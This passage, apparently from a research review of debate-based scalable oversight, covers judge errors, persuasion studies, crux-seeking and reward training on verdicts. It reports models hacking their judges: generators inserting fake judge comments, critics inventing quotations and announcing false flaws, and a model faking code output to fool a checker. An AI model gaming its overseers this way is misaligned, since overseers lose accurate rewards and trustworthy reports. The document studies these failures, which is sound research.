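All these results assume the judge answers correctly about the smallest claims. Irving describes debate as a fast way to evaluate a very large computation. Without debate, one could in principle ask a human about every branch of the argument and combine the answers. If people's answers are biased in a way that would make the full computation go wrong, debate reaches the same wrong conclusion sooner. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) therefore lists good human input as a separate requirement, alongside a solution to obfuscated arguments.

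In the loan example, a small gap in the judge's ability is enough to produce the wrong verdict. Suppose the contract waives the late fee whenever a payment falls due on a weekend, and the judge always overlooks this clause. The clause matters on about ten of the 1,024 days, so the judge handles about 99% of the days correctly. If a model wrongly charges the fee on one of those ten days, that single error makes its final balance false. The honest opponent leads the judge to that day, but the judge overlooks the waiver and sides with the false balance.

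The winning model may have honestly misread the contract in the same way as the judge. This problem is serious once models exceed human experts. If one committee member has learned a mistaken belief from human writing and another has not, disagreement routing will correctly flag the question, but the expert, who shares the belief, will pick the wrong answer. Experts are therefore especially likely to misjudge disputes in which a model has surpassed them.

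The honest model can still try to correct the judge's misconception, for instance by quoting the waiver clause. That helps when the judge can recognise the correction. But in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) examined 12 failed debates about logic puzzles. In 11 of them the judge, itself a language model, made a logical error, often after the losing side had pointed out the flaw.

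Asking a judge the same question repeatedly can correct random slips but not systematic mistakes, which are even more harmful when a debater can choose which claim to rest its case on. Suppose the judge always misjudges the same 1% of small claims, and each way of arguing for a false answer has an independent 1% chance of ending in one of them. A debater with 300 ways to argue has a 95% chance that at least one will work, even though the judge would be 99% accurate on a random sample of claims.

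*What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (Voudouris, 2026) argues that debaters can steer their arguments towards a judge's blind spots. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) calls this judge hacking. It cites a theoretical analysis, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026), which shows that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. Carro and colleagues describe the analysis as requiring judges who are reliable on the worst claim a debater could steer them to, not only on the average claim. A separate question is whether models learn to exploit these errors when they are trained with rewards that depend on verdicts.

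Voudouris proposes juries as a partial remedy. They help when the jurors make mostly different mistakes, but they can make a shared bias worse. If each juror independently has a 20% chance of being wrong about a claim, a jury of three deciding by majority vote is wrong 10% of the time. If a common misconception raises each juror's chance to 60%, a jury of three is wrong 65% of the time and a jury of seven 71%.

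*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) separates the human answers, H, from the debate procedure that uses them, M. The procedure includes when people are consulted and how they are trained. The combined result, M(H), must be safe. A good M can average out random errors by consulting people often enough. To withstand systematic errors, M must be designed so that a limited number of wrong answers cannot change the result, for example by requiring several separate lines of evidence for a conclusion.

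Any such design has to assume how many answers will be wrong. In a reply to Irving's post, Wei Dai asks how to choose that tolerated error rate. Planted questions can't be used to estimate how many errors come from misconceptions nobody has discovered yet, and those misconceptions are the most likely to decide disputes beyond expert level.

### When both answers are wrong

Finding a real error in one answer does not show that the other is right. Suppose model A handled day 649 of the loan correctly and model B did not. A may still have made a mistake on day 900, and comparing the records won't reveal it because the two balances already differ by then. B could accept A's balance for day 649, recalculate the remaining days, and object again if its result still differs from A's. The judge can repeat the search until B has no objections left. Each search takes about ten comparisons.

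Debates in ordinary language need a similar option for cases where both models are wrong, as they were in 18 of Committee C's 58 disputes. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the judge marks each debater correct or incorrect separately, so it can reject both. This is harder for the judge, which must decide whether each answer is right, not just which is better.

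It may also change the models' incentives if their rewards depend on the verdict. Kovařík and Carey warn that debaters have a reason to cooperate once one side's gain is no longer the other's loss. For example, if both are rewarded when both answers look good, each may keep quiet about the other's mistakes.

### Premises that nobody contests

Debate resolves only the points on which the models disagree, so it can miss errors they share. Suppose both models misread the contract in the same way on day 200 of the loan. Their balances on day 512 then match, so the search continues in the second half and never checks day 200. The judge correctly decides day 649 in favour of A, but A's final balance is still wrong because of the earlier error.

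The same can happen in any argument that starts from shared assumptions. Suppose two of the models trained on medical texts from 1975 disagree about which acid-reducing drug would heal a patient's ulcer. They might compare the trials carefully, and the judge might correctly decide which drug reduces acid more, but neither model would mention bacteria.

Competition does not solve the problem of shared mistakes, because a debater has no reason to attack a premise it believes and little reason to attack one its own case also needs. Shared mistakes can therefore prevent some disputes and leave errors unchallenged in others, so the judge may choose the better of two arguments and still reach a wrong verdict.

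An overseer could ask a third model with no stake in either answer to look for false premises. This would help only if the third model did not accept the same false premise. The judge could also check some undisputed steps at random, but this would add back some of the checking that the step search was meant to avoid. If both models made the same mistake on one of the 1,024 days, ten random checks would have about a 1% chance of finding it.

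## What experiments show about judges who know less

Researchers can only measure a judge's accuracy on questions whose answers they already know, so they have to set up experiments where the judge knows less than the debaters. Some hide a document from the judge, some pick a subject the judge has never studied, and others use a judge that can see the whole problem but is worse at solving it. An expert whom AI models have overtaken mostly resembles the last kind of judge, because the expert can usually read the same papers and data as the models.

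### When the judge lacks a text

Early experiments, summarised by Carro and colleagues, hid a document from the judge. In 2022, short debates did not help judges answer hard questions about a long passage. In 2023, debate beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, when the debaters could read the passage and the judge could not. In 2024, debates between stronger language models helped weaker models judge, especially when the debaters were more persuasive. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues then tested judges that could see everything the debaters saw, and debate no longer consistently beat having the judge answer alone.

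A debater can help a judge who can't see a passage by quoting the decisive sentence, which the judge can read as well as anyone, but quoting doesn't make up for a judge's inability to follow a proof.

In a later experiment on claims about COVID-19, the AI models had both documents and knowledge that the judges lacked. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people as judges, half with mainstream views of the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o argued over three rounds about whether a claim was true, citing sources supplied by the researchers, and the judge could question either one. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debate to 70.1% after it. In consultancy, where a single model argued for the right answer half the time, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

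Much of debate's advantage came from judges keeping answers that were already right. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of debate sessions. Across all judges, only 49.3% kept a correct first answer when the consultant argued against it. Sceptical judges improved under both procedures, and the difference between the two was not significant.

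Judges were still overconfident after a debate. Rahman and colleagues graded judges by Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. For comparison, someone who was right 70% of the time and always claimed 70% confidence would score 0.21.

### When the judge lacks the facts

Carro and colleagues gave neither side any documents. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, covering ten little-known developments in science and technology. One topic was mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words. Participants answered before and after reading a single debate.

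About half of the 507 participants started with a false general belief about their topic. For example, someone might believe that supersonic airliners never existed, and then have to judge whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only supported early research. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy, a change that chance could easily explain.

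The evidence for a gain from debate is weaker than it looks. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. In a group that small, 53 right answers are not clearly better than coin flips, and this group happened to start well below the others, which all began near 50%. Results from a second group, whose members read a debate and then discussed it with one another, offer some support for the gain. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after reading, but this increase was not significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and the discussion did not raise accuracy further.

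The best human result came from combining separate verdicts. Carro and colleagues weighted each person's vote by their stated confidence, so one judge who chose A with a confidence of 90 would outvote two who chose B with 40 each. Group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Simple majority voting reached 62.5%.

Weighting verdicts by confidence can work because confident judges were right more often. Judges reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 for only 27.6% of the pooled individual verdicts. Of these, 75.0% were correct, compared with 61.3% of all the verdicts. A project could accept the confident verdicts and leave the other disputes open, but a quarter of the accepted verdicts would still be wrong.

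### How far rhetoric moves a verdict

A debater may also win through style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, built debates from four detective stories with known solutions. One model accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the original story most often thought guilty. The researchers then had a model rewrite one side's speeches in one of four ways:

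- returning to information the judge had already heard, to anchor the judge's view
- adding length and an extra supporting reason
- using logical fallacies
- using technical or legal jargon

Each trick was applied equally often to the true and the false accusation. The 369 participants had not read the story, and each judged one debate.

The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If judges would otherwise split evenly, about 59% would pick the side with the trick. None of the four tricks had a significant effect alone, because few participants saw each one. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six language models towards the side with the trick and swayed none the other way. Their estimate therefore applies to manipulation selected for its effect, which is also the kind a debater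 set on winning would use.

Only 30% of judges correctly identified the side that was using a trick. Those judges chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Warnings might help, but this comparison can't establish that they do, because careful readers may be better both at spotting tricks and at solving mysteries.

Liu and colleagues also report a large effect of speaking order, with judges right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the truthful side always spoke first in two of the stories and always spoke second in the other two, so the second pair may simply have been harder. The two figures average about 52%, so these judges did little better than guessing in a task that required only facts from a short story and no expertise.

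Among the 242 participants who explained their choice, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Debate is meant to lead judges to this kind of small, checkable point, but it does not ensure that they will base their verdict on it.

Current models can be very persuasive when nobody argues back. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after discussing it by text with a model or a person. On a 100-point scale, the models shifted opinions 4.6 points more than 56 elite competitive debaters did, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. In another test, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an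 unrelated chat, talking to a model raised the average donation by 21p, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7p.

The models' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human length and speed, the models made about 12 claims and performed only as well as the debaters, who by then had received extra coaching. Participants were very poor at detecting falsehood. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at just 0.05 with participants' feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up.

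This is only indirect evidence about debate, because the proposals had no right answer and no opponent pointed out false claims. In a debate between equal models, both sides are equally persuasive, and that persuasiveness does harm only if it helps the false side more. But the results suggest that judges will rarely notice a false claim unless the other debater exposes it. They also support strict word limits, since a debater who makes 37 claims can easily hide the one that matters among the rest.

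### When the judge sees everything

Tasks with nothing hidden are closer to the expert's problem. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal used 976 programming-contest problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from a few example grids. A stronger model wrote and defended a solution, and a second copy of that model acted as critic, agreeing or disagreeing and giving reasons. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the first model defended its solution without a critic.

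The table shows the critic's effect. The score is macro-F1, which averages how well the judge recognises correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had done its own checking.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solves the task alone: debater, judge | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked for itself: without critic, with critic |
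|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | +7.3 or +14.0 points, depending on the prompt | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
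| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

The pair with by far the widest capability gap gained 14 points, so the size of the gap does not explain which pairs benefited. Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for a benefit. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the criticism rather than accept it on trust. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking after receiving criticism. There were only five pairs, and both conditions failed in the same two, so it is unclear whether either condition is enough by itself.

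Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the three pairs that improved, leaving out the later rebuttals changed at most 6% of the verdicts. These judges needed one good pointer to a flaw and gained almost nothing from the gradual narrowing of a dispute that debate theory describes.

The tasks also suit this kind of judge, because a judge that cannot find a puzzle's rule can still test a proposed rule on the example grids. The results are therefore good evidence only for disputes where checking an answer is easier than finding one.

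Carro and colleagues had machine judges assess factual statements. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a change that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the small Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of these judges already knew most of the answers, so they could learn little from debate and had many chances to be misled. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the gap between judge and debaters is neither very narrow nor very wide. That would fit the two declines, but human judges improved even though they were presumably furthest behind the debaters.

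The same experiments tested juries, which Voudouris had proposed as a partial remedy for judges' biases. Carro and colleagues told some judges to hold a true belief about the topic and others a false one, then let them deliberate. In panels of three copies of one model, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. When the panel had to reach a consensus, its accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference.

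Deliberation helped only when seven different judges took part, raising accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges differed in both their models and the personas the researchers assigned them, so it is unclear which difference mattered. For a panel of similar judges, it looks safer to collect the verdicts separately and count them.

### What a wider gap does

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how success changes with the abilities of both sides. They gave each model one Elo rating as a debater and another as a judge. Elo is the rating system used in chess, and a judge rated J succeeds against debaters rated D with probability

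1 / (1 + 10^((D − J)/400))

They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by people's votes on chatbot replies. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but did not have higher ratings as debaters. More capable debaters were therefore no harder to judge, probably because the honest debater improved along with the dishonest one. Two other datasets gave similar results, and on a fourth neither rating changed much with ability.

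If this holds more widely, only the judge's ability matters, and the debaters can keep improving without doing harm. That would be encouraging for oversight by human experts, whose ability stays roughly constant. But every judge in the experiment was a language model, and the debaters were models from 2025 or earlier.

Engels and colleagues also used ratings of this kind to estimate how often a chain of oversight would succeed, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step must succeed, so a chain of three steps that each work 90% of the time works 73% of the time. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated a success rate of 51.7% with debate, and lower rates for stronger systems. A 400-point Elo gap implies that people would prefer the stronger model's reply about ten times out of eleven. They calculated the 51.7%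 from fitted ratings, and nobody has run such a chain.

### Letting the models change sides

Debaters in all these experiments had to defend one position to the end. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, let the two models work together on their dispute:

1. Each model reads the other's latest argument and names the crux, the premise or step on which the two answers depend.
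2. It reconsiders how likely each answer is to be right.
3. It keeps its own answer or adopts the other one, and explains why.
4. The exchange ends when the models agree, or after five turns, and a weaker judge then gives the verdict.

Jiang and colleagues had two pairs of models independently answer expert-level multiple-choice questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. They kept the 620 cases in which a pair's answers differed and one was right. This is the only experiment here that used naturally occurring disputes, the kind that disagreement routing sends to an expert. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three question sets and two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

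| How the answer is chosen | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Judge after debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Judge after two separate arguments | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Judge after crux-seeking | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better model's first answer, no judge | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Crux-seeking clearly beat debate, whose verdicts were no more accurate than a coin toss between the two answers. The bottom row gives a harder comparison, which is simply trusting the better model in each pair. Crux-seeking was less accurate than this on average, and was more accurate for only one pair, by less than three points. But an overseer would have to know which model is better, and past expert level this may be only a guess based on easier questions.

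The judge hardly mattered in crux-seeking. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of disputes, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. A simplified version of Jiang and colleagues' formula shows the consequence:

accuracy ≈ P(both models settle on the right answer) + P(they still differ) · q

where q is the chance that the judge picks the right one of two competing answers. In a debate the models never settle, so accuracy is simply q. For a very weak judge, q is about one half, and crux-seeking wins if the models talk each other into the truth more than half the time. A better judge raises q but has almost no effect on crux-seeking. The results for GPT-4o and Claude fit this. With the weakest judges, crux-seeking was 6.3 points more accurate than debate, but with the two stronger groups of judges it was 3.7 and 2.8 points less accurate.

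### The agreement trap

Jiang and colleagues use the term "agreement trap" for disputes in which both models settle on the wrong answer. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, about 37% of the verdicts were wrong, and the models still differed at the end of only 12 disputes, so at least a third of all disputes must have ended in an agreement trap. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude's first answer was right in 63.6% of its disputes with GPT-4o, but after the two models discussed them, about 38% of the verdicts were right.

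How often each model changed its answer shows why. These figures are the fraction of turns on which a model did so, calculated from the published shares of each kind of move.

| Model | When its answer was right | When its answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o conceded almost every time, whether it was right or wrong, so its concessions were no evidence about the answer. Kimi abandoned wrong answers much more often than right ones, which helps explain why its pair did better. An overseer could measure this difference on questions with known answers before relying on two models to settle disagreements between themselves. The results on Humanity's Last Exam suggest that the measurement might not carry over to harder questions.

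When models discuss a disagreement and settle on a wrong answer, this is a serious problem for disagreement routing, because their original disagreement had correctly flagged an error and the new agreement looks like any other. An overseer who uses crux-seeking should therefore record the models' first answers and have the expert examine why a model changed sides, instead of treating the new agreement as settled.

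Jiang and colleagues also assume that both models follow their instructions and reason in good faith, and they acknowledge that a dishonest model would threaten crux-seeking as much as it would threaten debate. A model trying to get a false answer accepted could keep defending it until a partner like GPT-4o gave in.

Their accuracy figures also leave out disputes where both models are wrong. In Committee C, the hypothetical pair of very accurate models, one model is right in only 40 of every 58 disputes. If crux-seeking found the right answer in 62.1% of those 40, about 43% of all verdicts would be right.

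### From lay judges to overtaken experts

The human judges in these studies were members of the public, standing in for experts whom the models have surpassed. An expert is probably better than a lay judge at following a technical argument and knows where to look for evidence. But specialists had already established the facts these lay judges lacked, so the truthful debater had solid evidence to cite. On a question that no expert can answer, the evidence may be incomplete, and the expert may share the misconception behind the wrong answer. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

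Assigned positions probably make debate look better than it would be in practice. Rahman, Carro and Liu each told one model to defend a false answer. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier findings that models argue more effectively for what they believe, so a model that knows its assigned answer is false may argue for it poorly. In a real dispute, both models may have reached their answers honestly and have good arguments for them. When Jiang and colleagues used real disputes, verdicts after debate were right only 49.2% of the time on average, although the judges were also weak.

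Even if the human results carried over in full, human verdicts would remove few errors. The two models in Committee B each err on 10% of questions. They disagree on 1,040 of every 10,000 questions, and in 800 of those disputes one model is right. Trusting one of the models without oversight leaves 1,000 errors. The table shows how many errors would remain after human verdicts, including the errors the models share and the disputes in which both are wrong.

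| Accuracy when one answer is right | Errors left per 10,000 questions |
|---|---|
| 57.6% (Carro, one judge after debate) | 939 |
| 65.3% (Carro, several judges, weighted votes) | 878 |
| 70.1% (Rahman, one judge after debate) | 839 |
| 100% | 600 |

A project would therefore pay for 1,040 expert verdicts to prevent between 61 and 161 errors. The benefit would be even smaller if one model were right much more often than the other when they disagreed, as in Jiang's pairs, because the project could then trust that model instead.

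None of these experiments had experts judge real disputes between models on questions from the experts' own field. Researchers could run such a test by planting difficult questions with unpublished answers. They could give the questions to a committee of models, keep the ones the models disagree on, and have specialists settle half of them alone and half with the help of a debate. They would then need to compare the two sets of verdicts with each other and with the better model's first answers.

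## What happens when models are trained on the verdicts

The debaters in these experiments were not rewarded for winning. Developers have a good reason to change that, because verdicts can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that score well. A model trained this way learns whatever wins verdicts, including both giving right answers and exploiting the judge's regular mistakes, which is called judge hacking.

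### How training can spoil a good judge

Suppose a judge grades answers accurately, except that it approves any answer that opens by citing a textbook. The untrained model answers 70% of questions correctly and opens 5% of its answers with a textbook citation, whether or not the answer is right. The judge is wrong about only 1.5% of answers and would pass most audits.

During training, an answer with a citation always gets the reward, while an answer without one gets it 70% of the time. Citations therefore become more common until every answer has one. The judge then approves every answer, so if the model is still right 70% of the time, the judge misjudges 30% of them, even though the judge hasn't changed. Training also stops improving the model, because all its answers get the same reward.

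Random mistakes do much less harm. If a judge approves a fraction f of wrong answers and rejects a fraction g of right ones, with no pattern to either, then right answers earn more than wrong ones by an average of

J = (1 − g) − f

Many training methods compare several answers to the same question, so learning depends on J, the share of right answers the judge approves minus the share of wrong answers it approves. A judge that approves 30% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones has a J of 0.5, so the model still learns in the right direction, but at roughly half the speed it would with a perfect judge. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad et al., 2026) concludes that when J is zero or negative, more training does not improve the model and can make it worse. It also finds that, at the same J, wrong approvals often do more damage than wrong rejections.

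Some models can tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty rewards. In one, training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics benchmark from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

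In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of systematic mistakes by the checker. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a checker that approved any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it in front of mostly correct working, and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker, according to Gupta and Joshi's summary. When the word was "python", the model wrote lines of code and made up the result of running them, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%. The checker's error rate before training did not predict these outcomes, and a mistake that was very rare at first could still lead to collapse. Systematic rejections of right answers were less harmful, because the model learned to avoid whatever format the checker rejected.

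An expert's misconceptions are regular mistakes too, but a model can exploit a mistake only if it encounters that mistake often enough during training. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained models on programming tasks whose tests let some faulty programs pass. Faulty programs that passed did not become more common in any of the three model families, although nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs.

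### Training with a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether an opponent can keep a model from exploiting its judge. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model supplies the rewards. Each round of their debate has four steps:

1. A generator writes a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem.
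2. A critic reads the solution and responds to it.
3. A judge reads both and gives eight separate verdicts on whether the final answer is right.
4. The generator's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward is the rest.

One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class served as both generator and critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout and solved 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the experiment had a real capability gap. In the baseline, the judge saw the generator's solution without any criticism. Kenton and colleagues used the answer keys only to measure the results, not in either kind of training.

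They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge approved, TN the number of wrong answers it rejected, FP the number of wrong answers it approved, and FN the number of right answers it rejected. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

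In the baseline, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's correlation with the truth declined steadily. The generator learned to add comments written as if by the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Nobody had retrained the judge, so the generator had apparently learned to write solutions that led the judge to check less.

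With a critic, the judge's correlation stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after reading a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic therefore recovered about 45% of the difference between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the true answers. The lasting plateau matters more than the extra two points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when the baseline has peaked and would probably train past that point. But slower learning may explain part of the delay in judge hacking, because the debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate and spent only half of each batch on the generator's solutions. The comparison also rests on only three baseline runs and four debate runs.

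The results depended on limiting the critic to between 50 and 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote much longer objections and won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a post with the same title that accuracy then collapsed. They suspect that strong training against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will teach models to exploit its flaws unless something in the training counteracts this.

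Even with the limit, the critic did not become honest. Kenton and colleagues instructed it to confirm correct solutions, and it often did early in training but rarely did later, since it received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. It pointed out real gaps but also quibbled over the wording of problems and, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe, announced catastrophic flaws in capital letters. A critic trained like this would make a poor committee member because it would dispute both right and wrong answers. A project that trains critics should therefore not use their objections to decide which questions reach the expert.

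The behaviour got worse when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem. Letting the generator reply to the critic almost restored the accuracy reached with the normal judge. However, the replies contained bold type, capitals and accusations of their own, and were not the honest exchange that debate theory predicts.

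In another test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do so reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. This bears directly on experts whom models have overtaken, because the critic could learn to recognise the right answer but had trouble persuading the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or too hard to change.

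### When the critic beats the judge

*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with smaller models. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, debate again gave better answers than training on the judge's verdicts alone and worse answers than training on an answer key. But in the longer debates, the judge's accuracy dropped sharply after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

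The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. It often called the solution correct in its opening turn, then attacked it in its last turn, when the generator could no longer reply. A much stronger judge, the same Qwen3-30B model as the debaters, slowed this but did not prevent it.

The generator's accuracy kept rising anyway, because learning depends on J and not on the number of correct verdicts. J is the approval rate for right answers minus the approval rate for wrong ones. If a judge approves only 10% of right answers and 4% of wrong ones, J is 0.06, and right answers receive slightly more reward on average. The generator can learn from such a judge even though the judge rejects most of its right answers.

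Whether bad verdicts are acceptable depends on how the verdicts are used. Brown-Cohen and Kenton intend to use only the generator's first answer after training and discard the rest of the debate, so bad verdicts matter only if they make that answer worse. In disagreement routing, the verdict is the accepted answer, so a judge that rejects most right answers would ruin the labels even while the model being trained improved.

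The two experiments differed in several ways that could explain the critic's success:

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-30B |
| Problems | Hard for the untrained model | Mostly within the untrained model's ability |
| Critic's private reasoning | Any length | Up to 768 tokens |
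| Critic's visible text | 50 to 150 words | Up to 768 tokens per turn |
| Last turn before the verdict | Critic, or generator if it may reply | Critic |
| Debate runs reported | Four in the main comparison | One random seed per protocol |

The limit on visible text is the most likely explanation, since Kenton's critic also overwhelmed its judge when there was no limit. Kenton and colleagues emphasise the choice of problems. They think Wells's model could already solve most of its problems and judge the solutions, so Wells and colleagues had to handicap it by cutting its reasoning short. Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the game, which always reward the critic for a rejection and give it the last word. They suggest penalising the critic when the generator can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. The experiments agree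 more than their headline results suggest, because in both of them a critic free to write at length learned to exploit the judge.

It is unclear whether the critic needs training. An untrained critic would have no opportunity to learn the judge's weaknesses, but in Kenton's preliminary runs, fixed critics did no better than no critic. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) found otherwise using a less compute-intensive substitute for training, in which the generator produces up to 20 solutions and submits the one that does best with the judge. On ten programming problems, choosing solutions this way without a critic won more approvals but lowered accuracy. Adding an unoptimised critic removed this effect, and optimising the critic as well brought no significant gain. Ten problems are too few to settle the question, and picking from 20 attempts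 can't produce tricks that the model would almost never try without training.

The results on contest problems and grid puzzles in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also favour untrained critics. In the three pairs of models that benefited, adding a critic lowered the judge's rate of approving wrong answers by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while wrong rejections stayed about the same. Wrong approvals are the more dangerous mistake in training, so these verdicts should make better rewards. But Elasky and colleagues did not train any model on them. The shrinking evaluations in Kenton's baseline also suggest that training can erode the judge's own checking, and the benefit seemed to depend on that checking.

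### The judge's ability or the capability gap

If judge hacking gets worse as the capability gap widens, experts will become less useful as judges with every new generation of models, but if it depends on the judge's own ability, a competent expert might remain useful for longer. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate these explanations by training two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics against different judges, in 12 combinations. The judges marked each solution right or wrong without an answer key.

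Every judge Wang tracked approved more answers after training, but accuracy on new problems did not rise by more than four points in any combination. In the worst case, a judge with 1 billion parameters went from approving 62% of the answers to approving all of them, while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. The wrong answers that were approved were mostly fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In one, the model correctly worked out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the judge still approved the answer.

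Wang had planned two comparisons in advance to test the gap explanation. This is the first of them, with the judge's AUROC measuring how well it told right answers from wrong ones before training:

| | 3B judge, 0.5B model | 7B judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's AUROC | 0.844 | 0.873 |
| Model's accuracy before training | 33% | 61% |
| Judge's lead over the model (log-odds) | 2.40 | 1.49 |
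| Steps until the model fooled the judge half the time | 26 | 90 |
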